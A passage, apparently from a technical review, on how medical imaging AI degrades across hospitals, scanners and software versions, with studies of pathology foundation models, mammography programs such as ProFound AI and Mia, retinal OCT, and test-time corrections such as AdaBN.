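| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
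| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The stronger the link between hospital and disease, the better the network did at the two hospitals. Its AUC in Indiana was highest when there was no link. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, but the growing gap between the last two columns is clear.

Other networks identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. A metal token that technicians place beside the patient helped reveal the source, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. The problem can also occur within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished their images without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department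 (41.1% against 32.8%).

These experiments prove that a network can use the hospital as a shortcut, but not that it recognises the hospital only by its equipment. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 on average and the NIH's were 47. Most of the Mount Sinai images showed patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and Mount Sinai's labelling software more readily counted a possible pneumonia as pneumonia. The network could have used some of those differences too.

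Damage added to test images would not reveal the shortcut. If all the images in Zech and colleagues' mixed test were blurred, the network could probably still recognise the hospital, and the link between hospital and pneumonia would be intact. The AUC might hardly change, and the network would appear robust. Stronger damage could hide the hospital and lower the AUC, but it would also lower the AUC of a network that relied on signs of disease in the lungs. To expose the shortcut, researchers have to change the relation between hospital and disease, as Zech and colleagues did in training, or test at a hospital where the relation does not hold. Software could also make images from one hospital look like those from the other, but that would test a particular change of equipment, not general corruption.

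### Reading the hospital from tissue

Tissue slides also carry such signatures. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied more than 3,000 patients with six kinds of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), to which many hospitals and tissue banks contributed. Networks identified the contributing site from a slide with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Normalising the stain made this harder, but the average AUC stayed above 0.85 with every method.

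The patients differed between sites too. Those with breast cancer differed in age, ancestry, receptor status and progression-free survival. Howard and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the site from patients' clinical records instead of the slides. Its average AUC was only 0.623, which suggests that most of the signature is technical. The comparison isn't conclusive, because tissue can show biological differences that clinical records don't include.

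Howard and colleagues also simulated the two causes separately with slides from one hospital. They trained networks to pick out 23 of 69 patients. In some runs, more of the 23 had tumours without the oestrogen receptor, which changes how the tissue looks. In others, software added a staining artefact to their slides. When all 23 patients' slides had the artefact, the AUC was 1.00, and it was still at least 0.934 after normalisation. These values are similar to those for real sites, which the researchers took as further evidence that technical differences dominate.

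The signature inflates published results when developers put slides from the same site in both the training and test data. Howard and colleagues compared that practice with a split that keeps each site's slides together. Across 58 characteristics, such as mutations, tumour stage and ancestry, the AUC fell by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 characteristics that networks could predict under the usual split, networks could no longer predict 20 under the stricter one. The stricter split removes both equipment-based and patient-based shortcuts, so the size of the drop does not show which were more common.

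These networks learned from scratch which features to use. Foundation models learn from many more slides, which could in principle have helped, but their embeddings still reveal which medical centre an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of them on 2,000 TCGA images from five cancers and five contributing centres. A simple classifier identified the centre from the embeddings with 93% to 99% accuracy, but its accuracy for cancer type was at most 83% for any model.

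To compare the two kinds of information, they introduced a robustness index. It takes the 50 images with the closest embeddings to a given image and counts, over the whole dataset:

R = neighbours with the same cancer / neighbours from the same centre

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 0.74. Classification errors were also linked to the centre. When a nearest-neighbour classifier confused breast and bowel cancer, de Jong and colleagues checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. Each cancer had images from five centres, so if the centre made no difference, a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the same centre as the image being classified. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

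PathoROB, which Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, is a larger version of this test. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where part of the team works, says it covers 20 foundation models, 34 medical centres, 28 biological classes and about 100,000 image patches. According to Filiot and colleagues, the images come from Camelyon, TCGA and a collection of oesophageal cancers. The PathoROB team selected them to balance classes and centres.

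PathoROB also has a new robustness index. It ignores neighbours that share both the diagnosis and the centre, and those that share neither, because they don't show which of the two made the embeddings similar. It uses only the two informative kinds:

RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from a different centre, and OS is the number with different biology from the same centre, both added up over all images. An index of 1 means that all the neighbours counted share the image's biology but not its centre, and 0 means the reverse. Suppose an image has 50 neighbours, of which 40 share both its diagnosis and its centre, six share only the diagnosis, two share only the centre and two share neither. The old index is 46/42, or 1.10, which makes biology and centre look almost equally influential. The new one is 6/8, or 0.75, because it leaves out the 40 uninformative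 neighbours that share both.

None of the 20 models was fully robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which reported the results before their journal publication, gives a range of 0.463 to 0.877. According to BIFOLD, classifiers could identify the centre from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. One classifier had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal, the same error as in the invented example above.

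Models trained on more slides tended to score higher in PathoROB, with a correlation of 0.692. Thiringer and colleagues saw no such advantage in their rescans, where Virchow2 was among the least robust models. Both results can be right, because PathoROB measures whether tumours from different hospitals resemble each other more than they resemble healthy tissue from their own hospital. A model can pass that test by a wide margin even if all its embeddings shift when the scanner changes, which is enough to change the predicted probabilities. A hospital about to replace its scanner would learn more from the rescans.

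### A dispute about the index

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, accept the idea behind the index but object to how it summarises the data. The index counts neighbours without measuring how close they are, and its single score for the whole dataset can hide a group of images on which a model does badly.

It also leaves out images that have no informative neighbours. On Camelyon, the procedure checks only 11 neighbours per image, and most of them share the image's diagnosis and centre. Only 10% to 46% of the images contribute to the index, depending on the model, so two models' scores can be based on different images.

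Their replacement, CRoMa, looks further out until it has found the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind. With d_SO and d_OS for the average distances to them:

CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Each image gets a score between −1 and 1. A positive score means biology dominates. If the five matches from other centres are at an average distance of 0.20 and the five misleading images from the same centre are at 0.30, the score is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2.

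Virchow2 and CONCH, the best of 20 models on Camelyon, also had that median score. The worst, Hibou-L, had a median of −0.44. Thirteen models had positive medians, but all 20 had some images with negative scores. The share of images with a score of zero or less ranged from 9% for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. DINOv2-B, a network trained on ordinary photographs, had a higher median than 11 of the pathology models, although it was worse than all of them at telling tumour from normal tissue. Training on slides evidently makes models better at recognising tumours but doesn't always reduce the centre's influence.

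The two measures rank models almost identically on Camelyon (a correlation of 0.95), so the dispute matters less for choosing a model. Grisi and colleagues also trained classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between centre and diagnosis, much as Zech and colleagues had done. Models with higher CRoMa scores lost less performance, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 at the training centres and 0.64 to 0.85 at new ones. The old index predicted losses at the training centres about equally well. CRoMa's main advantage is that it identifies the individual images at risk.

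Overlap with the training data can distort either measure. Midnight-12k ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on images from TCGA, the only collection it was trained on. The index may also soon stop separating the best models, since the fine-tuned models in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* converge on about 0.9.

Neither measure separates the effects of equipment from differences between patients. Both treat any difference between centres as irrelevant to biology, though Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that a centre label combines several sources of variation. If one centre's patients have more aggressive tumours, the embeddings should differ between centres, and a model that captures this difference correctly may score lower as a result.

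### Comparing manufacturers in radiology

Sorting images by scanner instead of by hospital comes closer to isolating the effect of equipment. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) sorted seven public collections of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans this way. They trained a network on images from one manufacturer's scanners and tested it on images from the same manufacturer and from others. On the other manufacturers' images, the AUC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-rays and 0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest that CT is affected least because its settings are more standardised. Adding random noise to the training images did not improve performance on the other manufacturers' scans, so training for this common corruption did not replace data from those scanners.

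The patients are different on each manufacturer's scanners, however, and Guo and colleagues did not match them. The largest drop shows how much this could matter. A network trained on prostate scans from Siemens machines had an AUC of 0.791 on other Siemens scans and 0.505, no better than guessing, on scans from other manufacturers. But a network trained on those other manufacturers' scans reached only 0.692 on them. The total drop of 0.286 therefore has two parts:

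0.791 − 0.505 = (0.791 − 0.692) + (0.692 − 0.505) = 0.099 + 0.187

About a third of the drop occurs even with a network trained for the second group, which may have had harder cases, poorer images or less training data. The remaining 0.187 results from training on the wrong group. That is still large, but it could be due to the scanners or the patients, particularly as the scans came from three hospitals. The ranking of MRI, X-ray and CT is also tentative because it rests on two MRI collections and one X-ray collection, and the other MRI collection, of breast scans, had an average drop of only 0.034.

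### When the patients change

Suppose a laboratory had a perfect correction that made every scanner and stain produce the same image of the same tissue. In Castro and colleagues' notation, P(X∣Z) would then be equal everywhere, but P(Z), P(Z∣Y) and P(Y) could still differ. The Camelyon17 slides show how much this might matter. Imagine a model that finds 98% of metastases over 2 millimetres, 80% of those between 0.2 and 2 millimetres and 40% of smaller ones, whatever the equipment. With the mix of slides from LabPON and Rijnstate, it would find:

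LabPON: (25 × 0.98 + 4 × 0.80 + 7 × 0.40) / 36 = 85%

Rijnstate: (11 × 0.98 + 22 × 0.80 + 7 × 0.40) / 40 = 78%

The seven-point difference comes entirely from the size of the metastases, so recolouring the Rijnstate slides would not reduce it. The developers would have to train the model on more small metastases, or the hospital would have to accept that its cases are harder. Likewise, changing the scanner would not make up for a cancer subtype missing from the training data.

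De Jong and colleagues argue that developers probably can't remove a centre's influence from the embeddings afterwards without bias, because the centres' patients also differ in medically relevant ways such as cancer risk. A correction that makes two hospitals' embeddings more similar may erase part of a real difference in disease between their patients.

Stratifying, which means comparing similar cases with each other, is the simplest way to separate the two causes. In the example above, the detection rates within each size group are the same at both centres, so the mix explains the whole difference. If the rate had fallen in every group, the equipment would be a more likely cause. Matching works similarly. For each patient at one hospital, researchers look for a patient at the other of similar age and with the same subtype and stage.

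Both methods can only account for recorded traits, and they need similar patients at each hospital. Zech and colleagues' X-rays from Indiana all came from outpatients. Most of those from Mount Sinai came from inpatients too ill to move, so few of the Mount Sinai patients would have had a good match in Indiana.

Factorial sampling takes equal numbers of images from every combination of hospital and diagnosis. PathoROB includes 94 sets of this kind, each with two diagnoses from two centres. Within such a set, the hospital does not predict the diagnosis, so a model cannot use it as a shortcut. But tumours from one hospital may still be larger or more aggressive than tumours from the other, so a difference between the hospitals could come from the equipment or from the patients.

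For slides, a more decisive design is to exchange the glass. Two hospitals each scan their own slides and then the other's, and the same model reads all four sets. With invented values for its AUC:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Slides from hospital A | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Slides from hospital B | 0.84 | 0.75 |

An ordinary comparison between the hospitals would show only the drop from 0.90 to 0.75. The exchange shows that changing the scanner lowers the score by 0.08 or 0.09, and changing the slides lowers it by 0.06 or 0.07. The drop from changing the slides still combines the effects of stain and patients. The hospitals could separate these by also exchanging unstained sections, as in the staining experiment by Chai and colleagues. With X-rays, an exchange would require a second dose of radiation for every patient, so matching and stratifying are more practical.

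## Clinical systems on different equipment

Breast screening is a good test of how well AI products work on different equipment, because a screening programme examines thousands of women in much the same way, often on machines from several manufacturers. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran the commercial program ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from six sites of a Swiss screening programme in 2022 and 2023. Each site used one type of machine at a time, made by Siemens, GE or Philips.

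ProFound AI gives every examination a score of up to 100, with higher scores indicating greater confidence that cancer is present. The median score was 10 on the Siemens machines, 8 on the GE machines and 3 on the Philips machines. The gap was much wider among the cancers that the programme's radiologists had found, with medians of 75 on Siemens, 74 on GE and 28 on Philips.

### One threshold for three machines

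The radiologists had read all these images without AI. Blum and colleagues simulated letting the program alone decide which women to recall for more tests. Of the 130 cancers in their data, the radiologists had found 115 at screening. The other 15 were interval cancers, diagnosed within a year of a screening that had seemed clear.

To set the decision threshold, they looked for the score with the highest Youden index:

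Youden index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the program flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer that it leaves unflagged. For all the machines together, the best threshold was 23. Blum and colleagues then repeated the search for each machine separately:

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
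| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| **Shared threshold** | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Women flagged | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
| **Separate thresholds** | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Women flagged | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |

With the shared threshold, the program missed 16 of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found, and 12 of those 16 were on Philips images. Separate thresholds lowered the number of missed cancers to 14 and made a bigger difference to false alarms, since the share of all women flagged fell from 18.6% to 12.7%.

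The program still did worst on Philips images. With its own threshold it flagged 27 of the 35 cancers there, while the radiologists had found 33. On Siemens images it flagged 65 of 74, and the radiologists had found 62. The comparison favours the radiologists, since most of these cancers are in the data only because radiologists found them, but this bias applies to all three machines.

It is less clear that the program ranks women worse on Philips images. With the separate thresholds, it raised false alarms for 8% of healthy women on Philips and 12% on Siemens. A lower Philips threshold would have caught more cancers but raised more false alarms. The Philips sensitivity of 77.1% is also uncertain because it is based on only 35 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 90%. Blum and colleagues had too few cancers to choose the thresholds on one group of women and test them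 on another, so all the results with separate thresholds are probably somewhat too good.

Different women were examined on each machine, but differences between the patients are unlikely to explain the low Philips scores. After adjustment for age, breast density, family history, previous surgery and whether it was a first screening, the average score was 6.4 on Philips, 15.8 on GE and 16.6 on Siemens. Women examined on the GE machines had dense breasts most often, yet their scores were close to those from Siemens. Tumours on the three machines were also similar in size. The adjustment can't remove any differences between the sites, such as how staff position the breast.

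Blum and colleagues suspect the program had too little training on Philips images. An executive of iCAD, which makes the program, told them the training set held about 6 million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. They also mention image quality and the type of image processing as possible causes.

The score could mislead a radiologist who sees it while reading, even if nobody uses a threshold. A score of 28 is typical of a cancer on the Philips machines but falls well below the Siemens threshold of 37. Someone reading images from both machines in one session might therefore dismiss a suspicious finding on a Philips image because its score looks low.

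### New thresholds in the NHS

Google's mammography system had a similar problem in England, but with scores that were too high. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested it on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. They followed the women's records for 39 months, so they could also count many cancers that nobody had seen at the original screening. The system found 54.1% of all the cancers, and the first human reader found 43.7%. The system's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against the reader's 95.2%.

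Performance was essentially the same on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines, but it differed between two Hologic models. The system would have recalled 6.3% of women examined on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those examined on the newer Selenia Dimensions. Only 4,692 women were examined on the newer model, compared with 77,840 on the older one.

Kelly and colleagues then connected the system to two of the services, which cover 12 screening sites in London, for about two months in the winter of 2023–24. It read 9,266 new examinations without influencing anyone's care. They had set its thresholds from mammograms taken around 2016. After two weeks the recall rates were far above target, so they set new thresholds:

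| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI recall rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI recall rate, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The system still ranked cancers well, with an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts in both the old and the new data, so the problem did not show in the AUC, as with the rescanned tissue slides. The new thresholds only partly solved the problem. The aim was a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, but at service 2 the difference was still more than five points.

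Kelly and colleagues blame the eight years between the two sets of data. In that time, the services introduced newer machines, including the Selenia Dimensions, and the human readers became more specific. The mix of cases also changed, with more cancer in the second part of the trial than in the first.

Of the causes named, the new machines are the most plausible explanation for the high recall rates. The system's recall rate on the Selenia Dimensions in the old data was 10.9%, close to the rates at the start of the trial. Stricter human readers make the AI look worse by comparison but do not change how many women it flags. Extra cancers can't explain much, because fewer than 1% of the women had one, so even twice as many would add less than a percentage point to the recall rate. But eight years is long enough for the women being screened to have changed in ways that affect the scores.

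### Good results on four manufacturers' machines

The largest study of this question, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023), did not find this problem. It tested a program called Mia on 275,900 examinations from Britain and Hungary. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two people read each mammogram and a further reader or panel settles disagreements (arbitration). The study simulated replacing the second reader with Mia.

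They compared the result with the original double reading on machines from Hologic, GE, Siemens and IMS Giotto. On all four, double reading with AI was non-inferior on every measure, including recall rate, sensitivity and specificity. Non-inferior here means the data ruled out a result more than 10% worse, in relative terms, than the original. The cancer detection rate was 1% to 3% lower than with two human readers, depending on the machine. Several authors worked for Kheiron, which developed Mia, but an outside research organisation carried out the main statistical analysis.

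Simulated double reading is a forgiving test of an AI, though. When Mia and the first reader disagreed, Sharma and colleagues used the historical arbitration decision. If there had been no arbitration, they used the second reader's opinion, which in those cases matched the first reader's. Either way, the outcome was the one the woman had originally received:

| First reader | Mia | Simulated outcome |
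|---|---|---|
| Recall | Recall | Recall |
| Recall | No recall | Same as in reality |
| No recall | Recall | Same as in reality |
| No recall | No recall | No recall |

Mia could change the outcome only when it agreed with the first reader. If a new machine had made it flag every healthy woman, most of those false alarms would not have appeared in the third row, because the first reader had not recalled most of these women. They would have led to more arbitration instead, which did rise, from 3.3% of examinations to 12.3%.

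Mia's results on its own are better evidence that the equipment made little difference:

| Centre and manufacturer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds, Hologic | 79.9% | 89.2% |
| Nottingham, GE | 76.9% | 89.6% |
| Lincolnshire, Siemens | 77.3% | 89.9% |
| Hungary, IMS Giotto | 85.7% | 96.1% |

Mia's results are very similar at the three British centres, although the manufacturers process their images differently and Mia used thresholds set in advance on other women. If one of these machines had shifted the scores as much as the Philips machines did in Switzerland, the specificity would probably not have stayed within one point across the centres.

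Sensitivity and specificity were both higher in Hungary, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to regional differences. Each manufacturer's machines were at a single centre, so the data can't separate the effect of the machine from that of the place. However, a machine that only raised or lowered all scores would have improved one measure and worsened the other. Part of the difference in sensitivity may come from the follow-up, which counted interval cancers for two years in Hungary and three in Britain.

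### A software update in Scotland

Mia did much worse in Grampian, in north-east Scotland. The screening service there had five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. Mia's developers had calibrated it on machines from several manufacturers, including the older Lorad Selenia, but had not evaluated it on this model. On 55,916 examinations from 2016 to 2019, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women at its preset threshold, compared with the 5.0% the service recalled. Its AUC was 0.95, so it ranked the examinations well but used the wrong threshold.

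Kheiron then used some of the Grampian data to set a local threshold, which exposed a second problem. Mia's monthly recall rate had jumped from 8–13% to 24–39%, although Mia itself had not changed. The jump came on a different date on each of four machines, each time coinciding with an update of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, received no update.

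This is some of the clearest evidence from a working clinical service that measurement can shift on its own. A change in the local population would have affected all the machines at about the same time, but the same machines at the same service produced different scores before and after the update. This comparison is close to a rescan study, without the second dose of radiation. The update did not adversely affect the human first readers, whose sensitivity was 85% before it and 88% after, and whose specificity stayed at about 95%.

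Kheiron eventually set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new, on Mia's scale from 0 to 1. On examinations not used to set the thresholds, Mia then recalled 13.0% of women and flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening. The first reader had recalled 5.4% and flagged 261.

The good results in Leeds and the bad ones in Grampian both came from Hologic machines, so naming the manufacturer doesn't adequately describe what a program has been tested on. Kelly and colleagues' comparison of the two Hologic models leads to the same conclusion. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection of about 40,000 mammography examinations, 71% of which came from Hologic machines. One version of the Lorad Selenia software accounted for 46% of the whole collection, but versions 1.7 and 1.8 on the Selenia Dimensions accounted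 for only 1.8% and 2.5%. A developer could train on such data, report that Hologic was well represented, and still have very few images like those from Grampian.

Equipment can also affect human readers. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) looked at seven features of how a mammogram is taken, including the machine version, the X-ray voltage and the compression of the breast. It covered radiologists and 11 AI models, and AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that such features influenced the performance of both.

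### A second retinal scanner

Much of the problem in these mammography systems lay in the threshold. In a system for eye scans, a scanner from another manufacturer caused a more basic failure that no threshold could have fixed. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes this system, which reads optical coherence tomography scans. These use reflected near-infrared light to make a three-dimensional image of the retina. The system recommends one of four referral options, from urgent referral to observation only.

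The system works in two stages. A segmentation network first turns the scan into a map that labels each point as one of 15 classes, such as a layer of the retina, fluid or an image artefact. A classification network then makes the recommendation from the map alone. De Fauw and colleagues trained the first stage on 877 scans in which people had outlined the tissue in a few slices, and the second on maps of 14,884 scans with known diagnoses. The second stage therefore contains nearly all of the system's knowledge about disease.

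On scans from the Topcon scanners used for training, the system gave the wrong recommendation for 55 of 997 patients, or 5.5%, about as few errors as the best two of eight experts made. On scans of 116 other patients from a Heidelberg Spectralis scanner, it was wrong 46.6% of the time. The segmentation network had mistaken the unfamiliar appearance of the tissue for extra layers of the retina.

De Fauw and colleagues then outlined tissue in 152 Spectralis scans and retrained the segmentation network on scans from both manufacturers, leaving the classification network unchanged. The error rate on the same 116 patients fell to 3.4%, or four patients. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

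| Scanner | Error before retraining | Outlined scans added | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg Spectralis (116 patients) | 46.6% | 152 | 3.4% |
| Zeiss Cirrus (61 scans) | 16.4% | 6 | 9.8% |

The Spectralis result closely fits Eastwood and colleagues' definition of measurement shift. The map corresponds to the features, and the old classifier worked again once a new first stage produced the right map. The result also rules out differences between patients as the main cause of the earlier failure. If the Spectralis patients had just had harder or different diseases, a classifier trained only on Topcon patients would have kept failing on them.

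De Fauw and colleagues point out that the design is limited because the map gives each point only one label, so the second stage loses any information the map leaves out. This loss did not matter for these diseases, since a single network trained directly on the Topcon scans had the same error rate of 5.5%. It could matter for diagnoses that depend on fine texture within a tissue.

The system contains five copies of the segmentation network, which normally agree wherever the image is clear. On the Spectralis scans, before retraining, their maps differed strongly from one another. A hospital could monitor such disagreement as a warning sign without knowing any diagnoses. The radiologists in Switzerland had no comparable sign, because they would have seen only a single low score.

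### Poor photographs in Thai clinics

Some problems in clinics look more like common corruptions than a change of instrument. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to look for diabetic eye disease. The nurses photographed the back of the eye. Before the system arrived, they usually emailed the photographs to an eye specialist in batches and waited one to two weeks for results.

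The system was meant to give an answer at once, but it rejected photographs below a certain quality. According to MIT Technology Review's article on Beede and colleagues' fieldwork, it rejected more than a fifth of all photographs. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs.

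This is still an acquisition shift by Castro and colleagues' definition, because the eyes are the same and only the recording is worse. But it differs from the mammography cases in almost every practical respect. The images had lost detail, people could see that something was wrong with them, and the remedy was better lighting or another photograph. The system's caution caused travel and delay, but the system did not give a confident wrong answer.

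A quality check of this kind would probably not have flagged the Philips mammograms. Radiologists found 94% of the known cancers on them, so there is little reason to think the images were bad. A hospital that tests its AI only with blur, noise and poor lighting could become good at filtering out damaged images but still have no protection against the AI's errors on good images from an unfamiliar machine.

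*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. It reports that the Thai system, as measured by specialists, was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatens sight. Of these patients, 31.5% were referred, including those with unusable photographs or poor eyesight as well as those with signs of disease. Accuracy alone would therefore not fully show how the system affects a clinic's work.

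### Approval and monitoring

Regulatory approval did not prevent the problems in Switzerland and Scotland. ProFound AI and Mia both carry the CE mark, which indicates that a product complies with European Union rules. ProFound AI's licence also covered every machine in the Swiss study, yet the programme and its radiologists did not know at first how much the scores differed. Approval of the imaging equipment does not rule out such problems either. All five machines in Grampian met the NHS's quality standards for breast screening, and the software update was a routine improvement.

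Kelly and colleagues want regulation to support continuous monitoring, and mention predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it intends to change an AI product and how it will test the changes. A plan could cover new thresholds for new equipment. But in Grampian another company's product changed, so a plan for the AI would have helped only if somebody had told the AI's developer about the update.

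Blum and colleagues also call for continuous monitoring, citing a 2024 statement by five radiology societies. They ask AI companies to disclose which machines produced their training images, and suggest that a screening programme could use the same type of machine at all its sites. If a new threshold isn't enough for a particular machine, they say, the programme should stop using the AI with it.

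Setting a threshold for every machine takes a lot of data. For Grampian, Kheiron received 16,204 examinations, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer. It then needed 35 more cancer cases because there had been so few since the update. Many screening centres would struggle to collect that much data or would lack the expertise to use it.

Checking sensitivity afterwards is harder still. Kelly and colleagues estimate that it takes 150 to 200 cancers found at screening to measure an AI's sensitivity in a group of women to within five percentage points. The same applies to women examined on one type of machine. The Swiss programme found 33 cancers on its Philips machines in two years. At that rate it would need about nine years to reach 150, and the software could change several times before then.

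Recall rates reveal changes much sooner, since every examination counts towards them and nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. The jumps in Grampian were obvious within about a month. Smaller changes are harder to see, because recall rates in Kelly and colleagues' trial varied considerably from week to week.

A machine that lowers the scores is more dangerous than one that raises them, because a low recall rate is less likely to draw complaints. On the Philips machines, the program flagged only 5.0% of women at the shared threshold, while the radiologists discussed the images of 8.2% in a consensus conference. A manager who looked only at the workload could have thought this was the best result of the three machines, even though the program was missing a third of the cancers.

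## Correction experiments and what they reveal about the cause of a shift

The strongest practical reason for separating the causes of a shift would be that they need different corrections. If one correction worked equally well for a new scanner, blurred images and a change in how common a disease is, a hospital could apply it without knowing the cause. Researchers have tested many corrections, and most need only unlabelled images from the new setting, which a hospital can collect within days of installing a scanner.

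### Updating a network's stored averages

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network on a familiar scale. For each internal feature z, it subtracts the feature's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

normalised z = (z − μ) / σ

The network stores each feature's mean μ and standard deviation σ from its training images and normally keeps using them on new images. Suppose a feature that responds to dark nuclei had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and a darker scanner raises the mean to 14. For an average image, the next layer now receives 2 instead of 0, a value that came from unusually dark images in training. AdaBN (adaptive batch normalisation) recalculates μ and σ from the new images and leaves the learned weights unchanged.

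In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), Schneider, Rusak and colleagues tried this on ImageNet-C. They argued that corruption tests often understate how robust a network could be, because the network has to classify each image as if it were the first with that kind of damage. A faulty microscope or a sandstorm affects many images in a row, and a network can adapt to them without labels.

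With all the images of one corruption and severity to adjust to, ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 62.2. With eight images it fell to 65.0, and with a single image to 71.4. For such small numbers, Schneider and colleagues mixed the new averages with the stored ones:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_old + n/(N + n) · μ_new

Here n is the number of new images and N is the weight of the old average. With N = 16, a single new image has a weight of 1/17. The variance σ² follows the same rule.

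Correction improved all 25 networks in a standard software library, typically by about 10 points. But it did not improve two networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. One network's error stayed at about 52, and the other's rose from 45.7 to 47.3.

AdaBN also helps when the hospital changes, raising accuracy from 55.8% to 84.0% in Eastwood and colleagues' experiments on Camelyon17. The same correction therefore works for simulated damage and for a real change of stain and scanner, probably because both change the means and spreads of a network's internal features. This result gives no reason to separate instrument changes from corruptions.

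AdaBN doesn't apply to most of today's pathology foundation models. They are vision transformers, which normalise each image by its own values and have no stored averages to update. AdaBN remains useful for smaller networks with batch normalisation, including one in the mitosis study below.

### Restoring the old features

A feature can keep its mean and standard deviation while the shape of its distribution changes. Eastwood and colleagues therefore stored more detail. Their method, from 2021, follows directly from their definition of measurement shift as a shift that restoring the old features would repair:

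1. The developers run the training images through the finished model and make a histogram of the values of each feature. They do the same for each class score before the model converts it to a probability.
2. They give the hospital the model and the histograms. The training images, which may be confidential, stay with the developers.
3. The hospital runs its own unlabelled images through the model and makes the same histograms.
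4. Software adjusts the feature extractor until the new histograms match the old ones. The classifier stays the same.

To measure the mismatch for one feature, they use the symmetric Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With p_b for the share of old values in bin b and q_b for the share of new ones, it is:

D = ½ Σ p_b · ln(p_b/q_b) + ½ Σ q_b · ln(q_b/p_b)

D is 0 when the histograms are identical. If the old shares in three bins were 20%, 60% and 20% and the new ones are 60%, 30% and 10%, D is about 0.36. The software minimises the sum of D over all the features and class scores.

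The software also trains the first block of layers for a while before it allows the next block to change. Early layers detect simple things such as edges, and later layers combine them into objects. If the early layers can detect the same edges in a brighter image, the later ones don't need to change.

The order in which layers were changed made a large difference on a set of distorted handwritten characters. Accuracy was 29.5% without adaptation and 46.2% with AdaBN. Feature restoration reached 74.4% when it changed all layers at once and 86.1% when it changed the early layers first, almost as high as the 86.8% from training on labelled examples of the distorted characters.

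For Camelyon17, Eastwood and colleagues trained a network at one hospital and averaged its accuracy over the other four. They compared their method with pseudo-labelling, which trains a network on its own predictions as if they were correct:

| Method | 5 examples per class | 50 examples | 500 examples | All (over 15,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| AdaBN | 82.6% | 83.7% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
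| Pseudo-labelling | 82.5% | 83.6% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| Feature restoration, early layers first | 84.5% | 87.0% | 89.1% | 89.7% |

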